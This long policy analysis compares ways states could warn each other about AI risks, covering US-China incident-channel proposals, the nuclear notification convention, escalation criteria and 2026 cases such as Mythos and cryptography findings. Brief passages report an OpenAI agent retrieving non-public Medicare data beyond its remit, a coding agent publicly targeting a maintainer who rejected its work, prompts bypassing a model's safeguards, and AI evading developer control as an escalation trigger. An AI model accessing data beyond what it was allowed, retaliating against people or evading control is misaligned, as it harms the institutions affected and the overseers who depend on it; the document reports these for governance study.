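### How many countries could send or receive a warning

Few countries seem to have arrangements for warning each other about AI risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference study led by Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using public information available up to 31 August 2026. It found that seven had "relatively stable arrangements" for notifying other countries of AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

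Seven is probably an overcount here, because the indicator combines notification with two other activities and does not separate warnings about test results from warnings about incidents. But the assessment used public documents, so it would miss any secret arrangement between allies, and it closed before the United States and China announced their channel.

The same countries do much better at watching for danger than at telling each other about it. Sixteen had stable arrangements for identifying and monitoring signs of risk, and 14 had them for taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation methods. The World Internet Conference concludes that countries still cooperate mainly through membership and dialogue, and that routine exchange of information is still at an early stage. It also lists cross-border notification among the capacities that countries need for catastrophic risks,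 and sees a demand for international early warning of such risks.

### Are the red lines clear enough to trigger anything?

A warning system needs both sides to agree on when a warning is due, and the existing red lines are probably too vague for that. The Beijing statement forbids systems that "substantially" help with weapons design, but it does not specify where the line falls between the slight help of a good search engine and the much greater help of a patient expert tutor. "Serious" financial losses and "unduly" increased power raise the same problem. Two governments could look at the same test result and disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed the line, and a government that wanted to stay silent could use this ambiguity to do so without lying.

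Some supporters of red lines share the worry. Participants in the Athens Roundtable session said that AI systems already help improve other AI systems continuously, which makes any particular limit look arbitrary. The Future Society reports that many also feared red lines would become "purely symbolic" without technical means of checking them.

A danger threshold can be arbitrary and still work. Aviation regulators expect aircraft systems to be designed so that a catastrophic failure happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. The exact number is arbitrary, but it is useful because everyone designs to it. A treaty could likewise state each red line in general terms and leave the measurements to a technical body, which would update them as tests improve. For cyberattacks, the body might maintain 50 well-defended practice networks and set the early-warning threshold at a model breaking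 into five of them without human help. People would argue about the choice of five, but if a model had broken into eight, there would be much less dispute that it was over the threshold.

A loosely worded threshold has also led to action at least once. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level depends on words like "many" and "hardened", yet the company paused some of its work on Astra because of it. OpenAI acted on doubt rather than proof, and states could apply the same standard to a duty to warn. Because a warning is a smaller step than a ban, states can accept more mistaken warnings than mistaken bans, though not so many that recipients stop paying attention.

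But OpenAI was judging its own model under its own rules. A government deciding whether to tell a rival about a valuable new ability would have a much stronger reason to interpret a vague threshold in its own favour, and participants in the Athens session expected governments to invoke national security to do so. An agreement between rivals therefore has to be worded precisely enough that staying silent would clearly breach it. That looks achievable for hacking, where a model either gets into a network or doesn't, and harder for biology, where testers mostly have to rely on substitutes for the real task. It looks hardest for AI systems that improve AI systems, where the change is gradual and the Athens participants thought no universal red line was possible unless the United States and China agreed on it.

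## The case for warning only of real-world events

People who would limit warnings to real-world incidents argue that incidents are easier to agree on than a model's capabilities. Two governments that can't agree on what counts as "substantial" help with a weapon may still agree that a port stopped working at a particular time. An incident has a date and a place, and the other side can often see part of it, so a government that stays silent risks getting caught.

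Suppose an AI agent built in California malfunctions and spreads through scheduling software that ports in Los Angeles and Shanghai both use. Cranes stop in both cities. Officials in Beijing might suspect an American attack, because an attack would look much the same. If Washington tells them within the hour that the agent is out of control and explains how to block it, Chinese ports recover sooner and retaliation becomes less likely. The warning also reveals little about who is ahead in AI, because Chinese officials can already see what the agent did. Telling Beijing that an unreleased model had broken into eight of 50 practice networks would reveal much more.

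Writers in several countries favour starting with shared dangers of this kind. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, excluding export controls and access to American models. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests organising the talks around misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions and systemic risks. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance grew out of narrow, practical measures. But the measures it lists for AI include testing before deployment, so it does not argue for warning of incidents alone.

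### The IAPS proposals

The most detailed plans come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Its July 2026 paper *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, proposes a dedicated line between the two governments for urgent AI incidents, narrow in scope and run by civilians. The State Department could lead on the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has testing agreements with the major developers. Its counterpart could be China's foreign ministry, working with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator.

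States would use the channel voluntarily. Elmgren and Koh propose no enforceable commitments, and they chose the word "notification" over "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like regulation. A three-tier framework would govern when and how each side uses the channel. It draws on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The messages would contain technical facts, and states would take accusations, intelligence and wider arguments about AI policy elsewhere.

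The plan also has to grant "no asymmetric advantage", and warnings about incidents meet that condition more easily than warnings about capability findings. If American developers reach each new level of ability a few months before Chinese ones, nearly all the warnings about new abilities would go from the United States to China. Accidents are spread more evenly, because a country with weaker models can still lose control of one, and may be more likely to if its developers are careless.

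A later and somewhat broader IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a standing body that would agree on definitions, routinely share information on risks and incidents, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The body is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese militaries have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea.

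### Would a laboratory finding count?

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that puts lives or property at risk because an AI system has malfunctioned or behaved unexpectedly, or because someone has compromised or misused it. The danger must also require an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow-onset problems, such as a gradual decline in a system's performance.

If a test on a company's own servers shows that a model can attack a power grid's control software, as in the earlier example, the finding fails at least two parts of the definition. Nothing has malfunctioned, and nobody has stolen or misused the model. While the model stays on those servers, it endangers no one, and emergency services have nothing to respond to. The test could perhaps count as a discrete event, and its result may have been unexpected. A model that reached a named threshold on schedule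 would fail a third part of the definition, because its behaviour was expected.

The definition probably applies once the model gets into a real utility's network, or thieves copy its parameters and spread them online, because the event only has to endanger people or property. So the IAPS position allows warnings before harm, as long as something has happened outside the test.

Read literally, this definition excludes some urgent findings. Suppose a model, working as its developer intended, discovers a flaw in software that half the world's banks use. The flaw would need an urgent, large-scale fix, but the channel would not cover it because there was no malfunction, compromise or misuse. Under the later proposal, officials could raise it as routine information about a risk, but would not have to.

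### Hotlines that went unanswered

Elmgren and Koh concede that existing channels between the United States and China have a poor record. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. A second line, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China left it unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

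ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a call that China's military did not connect as a sign of how an AI hotline might fall into disuse. In each of these cases, the two sides were quarreling over the event itself, and refusing to talk was a way of showing anger. An AI incident serious enough to need a hotline could easily cause a quarrel too, particularly if one country's system has hurt people in the other. This is a real weakness in waiting for events, because a government that passes on a test result does so before anyone has been hurt, when the other side has less reason to refuse to talk.

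The IAPS remedies of civilian hosts, technically trained staff and regular use between emergencies might help. Written messages would too, because they arrive even if nobody answers the phone. But scheduling regular meetings does not guarantee that they will happen. The maritime talks on which Godek and Elmgren base their plan were among those that China cancelled after Pelosi's visit, and they did not resume until 2024.

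Judging intent is also a problem. ChinaTalk describes a 2015 agreement in which both countries renounced cyber theft intended to give their companies a commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The IAPS channel would sensibly exclude clearly adversarial incidents that someone has traced to a state, but in the first hours of a cyberattack hardly anyone knows who is behind it, so officials would have to use the channel before they knew whether the incident belonged there.

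### The nuclear accident convention

The best legal precedent for warning of events is the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards. States adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine, and it took effect a month later. China signed on the first day. The convention has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

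A state has a duty to notify others when three conditions hold:

- There has been an accident at a facility or in an activity on the convention's list, which includes reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and transport.
- Radioactive material has escaped or "is likely to" escape.
- The release has crossed or may cross a border, in a way that could matter for another country's radiological safety.

The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every country that the accident may physically affect. It must give the accident's time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location. It must promptly follow up with whatever it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures. Each party keeps a contact point available at all times, which the published terms of the US-China AI channel do not yet provide for.

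The word "likely" means that a government can owe a warning before any radiation escapes. If a reactor has lost its cooling and the operators expect to vent radioactive steam by morning, the duty already applies. But the convention still requires an accident. In 1983, start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed Soviet specialists that inserting the control rods in a reactor of Chernobyl's type could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. That flaw contributed to the Chernobyl explosion three years later. The convention would not have required Moscow to tell anyone about the test, even if it had been in force in 1983. A finding that an AI model has a dangerous capability is more like the Ignalina result than the explosion.

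The treaty also leaves much to the notifying state. It sets no radiation level at which a release becomes significant and no number of hours for "forthwith". The notifying state makes both judgements, at least at first, and a party can opt out of binding dispute settlement. For accidents outside the treaty's list, Article 3 provides only that states "may notify". Nuclear weapons are not on the list, so reporting a warhead accident is voluntary, although the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they intended to report such accidents anyway. The treaty therefore makes notification a firm duty for power stations but optional for nuclear weapons. Frontier models are both commercial products and a source of military advantage, so it is hard to say which rule is the better precedent for them.

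A duty to report nuclear accidents is easier to enforce than an AI equivalent would be, because a government that hides a large release of radiation can expect its neighbours to find out. The Soviet government said nothing for two days after Chernobyl, until workers at Sweden's Forsmark plant detected the radiation. An AI agent that copies files from a foreign server releases nothing comparable for other countries to measure.

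### Ten incidents put to the test

What should count as an event worth telling other countries about? Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, reviewed incident rules from AI regulation, health, nuclear safety, finance and aviation. They started with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

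1. Did an AI system play a causal role?
2. Is the matter in scope, or excluded as, for instance, military?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related events?
5. What kind of harm is it, and how severe on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders?
7. Is the harm irreversible, with effects in other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that others may share?

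The outcome is escalation to an international response, an alert that offers information or support, or no action. The team then applied the criteria to ten documented cases.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked state group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, some of them minors, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
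| Researchers entered an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which nobody confirmed a role for AI | No action |
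| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of over 280 websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

A US-China channel built on the IAPS plan might not have carried a warning about any of the five cases that warranted escalation. States were behind the espionage and the two Russian campaigns, so those would go to other channels. The images and the psychological harm built up over a great many separate conversations, so they were not discrete events under the IAPS definition. The channel is meant for rarer and more sudden emergencies, but "incident" can still be nearly as open to interpretation as "threshold".

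Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the reporting rules in the EU and California, and found four design patterns that lead to missed cases. Some rules require a report only once harm is confirmed. A developer that discovers the theft of a model can't see what the thieves do next, so by the time anyone confirms harm, it may be too late to contain it. Other rules have each incident assessed alone, which misses harm that accumulates. Legal wording, such as a breach of "fundamental rights", can be impossible to apply quickly. And rules written for discrete events don't fit ongoing conditions like the half a million troubled ChatGPT users, because no single moment triggers a report.

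To deal with the first of these problems, the team proposes three conditions under which a case should go to other countries immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm:

- An AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the parameters of a model that would substantially help people misuse it if its safeguards were removed.
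- An AI system has evaded its developer's control.

Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that such cases leave little time to intervene and that no single party can see the whole path from cause to harm.

All three conditions describe something that has happened. A model that could give expert help with a weapon, but has given it only to testers, would probably not meet the first one. Gomez and colleagues consider escalation only once a risk has appeared in production use. They also considered novelty as a criterion but dropped it as insufficient by itself, so an unexpected capability jump would not trigger escalation under their framework.

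An incident-only rule can't always avoid revealing capability findings, though, because the condition on theft depends on one. Stolen parameters justify an immediate warning only if the model is dangerous, which somebody must already have established by testing it. A government that warns of the theft therefore also reveals the finding, at a time when criminals may already have the model.

The study shows how one careful group would sort events, but it can't show that events are a better trigger than findings. It covers only ten cases, none of which was a pure test result, and different assessors might have classified some of them differently.

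### The Medicare portal

A recent case casts some doubt on the claim that events are easy to see. In June 2026 an AI agent inside OpenAI, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

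OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff check that inbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

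OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. Australian officials did not notice it in that time, although the server was their own. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. Kobie (2026) also reported his criticism of the timing, in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

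Even when an event has an exact time, people can disagree about what happened, as they do here. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's own archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may simply have followed it. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told him it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's logs at that point.

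The IAPS definition also probably would not cover the breach. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and nothing about the breach called for an urgent large-scale response. It would probably merit at least an alert under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, as a near miss that revealed a weakness others might share. Others did share it, as OpenAI's agents had also accessed data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

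Supporters of incident-only warnings can fairly reply that the problem in this case was a missing procedure, not the use of incidents as the trigger. Australia could have known in mid-August if there had been a deadline, a staffed contact point and a duty on the company to report early. But the deadline would still have started only when OpenAI noticed the incident, and for most of the summer it hadn't. A warning in spring about the agent's abilities would have avoided that delay, but it would have been vague. It's hard to see how it could have pointed Services Australia to one badly configured statistics page.

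### Do disasters move states more than test results?

Some people accept all this and still prefer to base warnings on real-world events, because governments rarely agree to anything burdensome until something has gone wrong. Chernobyl is the standard example, and the convention did follow strikingly fast. But that speed also depended on other conditions. The fallout had crossed many borders, nobody doubted where it came from, and the IAEA already had the experts and the members, including the Soviet Union, to draft a treaty.

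Without those conditions, accidents have led to much less cooperation between states. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 changed American regulation but led to no treaty, because little radiation left the site. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the action plan that followed was voluntary. An AI disaster would often lack one of those conditions, clear attribution, as the argument over a single web portal suggests.

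Scientific findings can also move governments, though usually more slowly. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985, researchers reported a hole over Antarctica, and two years later states adopted the Montreal Protocol to phase the gases out. States acted on a measurement rather than a catastrophe, but the measurement showed damage already under way, and manufacturers had substitutes nearly ready to sell.

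One example from AI weakens the political case for waiting. According to Elmgren and Koh, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, seems to have shifted the Trump administration's approach to frontier AI. An executive order on oversight followed. They report that Mythos also worried Chinese experts on AI risk, and they see signs that the two governments' views of the danger are converging. Anthropic had found and disclosed the model's abilities, and no disaster had occurred. The Medicare breach can't explain the US-China channel, because Washington proposed the channel on 20 September, three days before Albanese made the breach public. If Elmgren and Koh are right, a warning about what a model could do helped bring about the talks in which the two governments agreed to discuss incidents.

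## The case for telling allies and withholding from rivals

Mythos may have helped bring Washington and Beijing into talks, but some of the people who worry most about such models would not want the two governments to exchange test results. They think a state should warn friendly governments about a dangerous new ability so that they can defend themselves, but should not warn a rival, which could use the information to catch up.

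Suppose an unreleased American model can take over the control systems of most water plants. If Washington notified Beijing, Chinese officials would learn that a current model can do this, which would help any laboratory decide where to spend its computing power. They would also learn something about where the United States stands in the AI race. If the notice named the equipment at risk or described the test, it might also contain clues to the method. Britain or Australia would learn the same things from a notice, but they have similar plants, have long kept American secrets and are not trying to overtake the United States.

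Mathematics gives the clearest example of the worry about method. If a government warns of a weakness in a particular encryption algorithm, every capable mathematician and everyone with a capable model who hears the warning learns where to look and that the search will succeed.

American agencies believe that Chinese developers already learn a lot from American models. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) joined two other agencies in accusing China-based companies of "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

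### Why some people treat a rival's lead as a danger

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible". Amodei doesn't insist on that order, but he wants a slowdown that leaves the American lead intact. The plan is mainly about speed, not warnings, but one can infer that a government that followed it would probably talk to its allies much more freely than to China.

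Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States and China are nearly even, almost nothing will stop them from pushing ahead, because AI has so much economic and military value. By this reasoning, a lead is useful for safety as well as for power, since it gives the country in front time to pause and fix a problem. A warning that helps the rival catch up would shorten that time.

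Amodei's company, Anthropic, takes the same position. In a policy paper published in May, it argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate in December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools to make them are the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, an article critical of him.

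Some American officials agree. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in June that China was months or perhaps weeks from matching American frontier AI. He called this a threat and wanted American agencies and infrastructure operators to use American models to find flaws before adversaries could exploit them.

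Critics question the premise. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it must be and how long it must last. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's beliefs to religious doctrine. If a few months' advantage on a frontier model doesn't turn into lasting military power, revealing it to a rival does less harm than Amodei's argument implies.

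Amodei's interview also contains a possible argument for telling the rival. He said both sides would keep going "absent very strong evidence of danger". A well-documented capability finding might be that evidence, and withholding it would leave the rival with one less reason to slow down.

Few people have set out this position as a formal notification rule, but the American government and American companies came close to following it three times in 2026.

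### Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had hacking abilities that posed a global security threat. The model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* counted 12 American technology companies in the core group, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

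Britain's AI Security Institute also received access. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the institute published its test results within six days of the announcement, and that two days later the British government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the risk and how to respond to it. This is good evidence that allies can use a warning. But Britain seems to have got its access from the company, and neither account describes a message from Washington to London.

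It is less clear what the US government received, and when. Farrell wrote on 24 April that the White House, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, was reportedly still seeking access for its agencies. By 12 May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) listed unnamed government agencies among those evaluating the model's hacking abilities. Britain's testers may therefore have had access before parts of the US government did.

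The European Union waited much longer. In April, Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked from the talks but had not been able to test it. The EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to comment. Schaefer reported that by mid-May the European Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic and still had no access. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office.

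Washington and Anthropic both seem to have kept the EU out. Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. Anthropic may have wanted the best outside testers with the least risk of a leak, as Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer. Law called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute, which had already tested at least 16 models. The Decoder blamed a lack of technical capacity in Europe rather than too much regulation. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, pointed to a legal gap, since Anthropic would have had binding obligations if it had put the model on the European market.

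European and Chinese officials still knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do, because Anthropic had told everyone. But the EU did not have access to the model, which its banks and software companies could have used to test their own defences. Much of the argument about "telling allies" in 2026 was really about this kind of access, and a government can tell allies about a model without letting them use it.

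### The June export order

The next case went badly for allies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that in early June the EU agreed with Anthropic that ENISA would get access to Mythos 5, the successor to the preview. Soon afterwards Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards. Within days, researchers showed that carefully written prompts could bypass those safeguards and make the model help with cyberattacks.

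The US Commerce Department responded with an unpublished export-control directive, which the legal publication Lawfare dates to 12 June. Anthropic says the order required it to block access to both models for everyone who was not a US national, including foreigners living in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for all users.

CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* traces the order to a threat report by Amazon, which persuaded the administration to issue it to Anthropic. CyberScoop and the German Marshall Fund don't mention any advance notice to allied governments, who appear to have found out when the models stopped working. The order distinguished between Americans and everyone else, so it treated Britain and Germany the same way as China.

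The order also withheld very little from China. CyberScoop reported that older Claude models and Chinese open-weight models could already do what the Amazon report described. In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Some leading figures said the order was self-defeating because it pushed allies away and weakened their shared defences.

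On 30 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a short list of US government bodies and Glasswing participants, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. That week a European Commission spokesman said the EU was looking forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about access to Mythos. This seems inconsistent with the agreement reported for early June, but perhaps the order halted the deal before ENISA could use the model.

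### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June, ten days into the shutdown, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint warning. These countries form the Five Eyes, the United States' closest intelligence-sharing alliance. The agencies expected models with advanced hacking abilities to become widely available soon, despite developers' efforts to restrict them. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen, acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), signed for the United States.

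The agencies advised organisations to replace old systems, patch faster, take equipment off the internet unless it needs to be online, and plan for attacks. CyberScoop pointed out that governments have given much the same advice for decades, and that the agencies cited no classified source.

Allied officials presumably discussed the statement in private before signing it, so it suggests that the five governments share at least a general judgement about where models are heading. But it reported no capability finding about a particular model, and anyone in Beijing could read it the day it came out. Four of the five countries also signed it while an American order barred their citizens from using the models of greatest concern.

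### The cryptography findings

The third case most closely matches the position as its supporters describe it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. They don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

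The companies told the US government "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret, and they have not named the algorithms. The one clue to the timing is a Reuters report, cited in KIberblick's *Anthropic und OpenAI bestätigen Krypto-Funde* (2026), that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October. If the findings caused the pause, American officials knew about them at least a month before the public did.

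The British government is the next one known to have heard. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as confirming that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms "currently in use". He referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made it and why the details were secret. He did not give the date his agency learned of it.

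It is less clear whether Germany received a classified briefing. By late November, rumours were circulating that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that banks rely on. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported on 30 November that the BSI's cryptographers were reviewing the claim "intensively". The Financial Times has since reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. On 3 December, a day after the NSA issued a similar call, the BSI urged stronger encryption, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). The BSI seems to have been working from public information, but it might have said the same things to protect a classified briefing.

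The published accounts from the first week of December don't indicate that Washington or the companies separately informed China or the EU as a body. The companies' statement mentions only the US government, and Whitehouse spoke only for Britain. China or the EU may still have received a classified message, which would leave no public trace. Britain's is known only because Whitehouse mentioned it to reporters.

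The US-China incident channel would not have required such a message even if it had been running, because the weaknesses were found in testing and nobody is known to have exploited them.

The US government may also have wanted secrecy for a reason that has little to do with the AI race. A weakness in encryption is valuable to an agency that reads other countries' communications, and a warning would encourage those countries to replace the weak encryption sooner. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later, and the NSA could do the same. No public evidence shows that this influenced the decision. But any finding with military or intelligence uses creates the same temptation, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check a government's claim that it withheld the finding for safety.

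Secrecy around such findings may soon become more formal. According to KIberblick's summary of a Reuters report, the NSA has proposed that it see any significant result from AI-assisted codebreaking first, and that AI company staff who do sensitive work of this kind hold security clearances. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have paused such research. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become binding. If they did, a company might need the NSA's agreement before telling even a friendly government about a result.

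### Publication in place of notification

All three cases ended in publication, and for many findings publication may achieve most of what a diplomatic warning would. When developers release a frontier model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests it went through and the risks that remain. Every government can read it on the same day, so nobody has to decide which countries count as allies or send a rival an awkward message.

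A separate notice to other states would often add little if the public can already use the model. The developer has already revealed its progress in the system card, and a foreign government can usually test the model itself. A state then can't withhold the news from a rival, and people who favour withholding don't generally ask developers to stop publishing.

Unreleased models are the hard case. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model used only internally may have none for months. A developer can still choose to publish, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with Astra, but foreign governments can't rely on that. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were unreleased, and the public learned of their results only after the US government had helped decide what to say.

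Anthropic had two findings about cryptography in the same week in December. One concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared this work with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, then published it for others to examine. Publishing it posed little risk because the attack would need a large quantum computer and an amount of computation that the reviewers called "galactic". The other finding was more dangerous because it affected systems in use today. The companies published neither the method nor the names of the algorithms, so publication gave other states almost no details of it.

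A vague public warning can still be useful when the remedy is already known. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies backed the advice the same day, according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). A Brazilian bank or a Chinese ministry could follow that advice without knowing which algorithm was weak.

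Publishing a remedy can also give away part of the secret. The NSA's guidance told operators of the most sensitive US networks to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that any of them were broken. KIberblick noted that a day later the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used tool for logging in to remote computers, changed its default key type in their development code without giving a reason. The change may have nothing to do with the findings. Still, a rival's cryptographers would certainly look at such guidance and code changes, and they would have more evidence to examine as more allies acted on a private warning.

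### Shared systems and excluded states

An obvious objection is that the excluded countries depend on the same infrastructure. Banks in Frankfurt and New York run much of the same software, and a failure in one can spread to the other, so an attack that starts in an unwarned country may not stay there. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, told Schaefer that European banks were among the most alarmed by Mythos, because it could quickly expose flaws in a sector that still relies on ageing software. Top American banks already had access. Timmers also warned that whoever controls the distribution of such a model controls a bottleneck, and that someone could turn the flaws it finds into weapons.

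Supporters can reply that the excluded countries still get much of the benefit. Project Glasswing went to companies that maintain software for billions of people, and when one of them fixes a flaw, the update also protects a hospital in Lyon or Chengdu. Whitehouse made a similar point about encryption, saying that people who use reputable services and install automatic updates will get the improvement without doing anything else.

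This reply is quite strong for mainstream software and weaker elsewhere. Many factories and utilities run equipment that nobody has updated in years, and their operators won't pay to replace it unless they know the danger has grown. Countries that build their own systems to avoid relying on American suppliers, the largest of which is China, benefit least from American patches.

Allies also don't always do much with what they learn in private. The NCSC has kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their deadline forward to the first half of 2027. Whitehouse did say that, after the discovery, nobody should treat the British dates as optional, and the agency may have taken steps it hasn't announced. But the visible British response in December was much smaller than in April,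 when the AI Security Institute could test the model itself.

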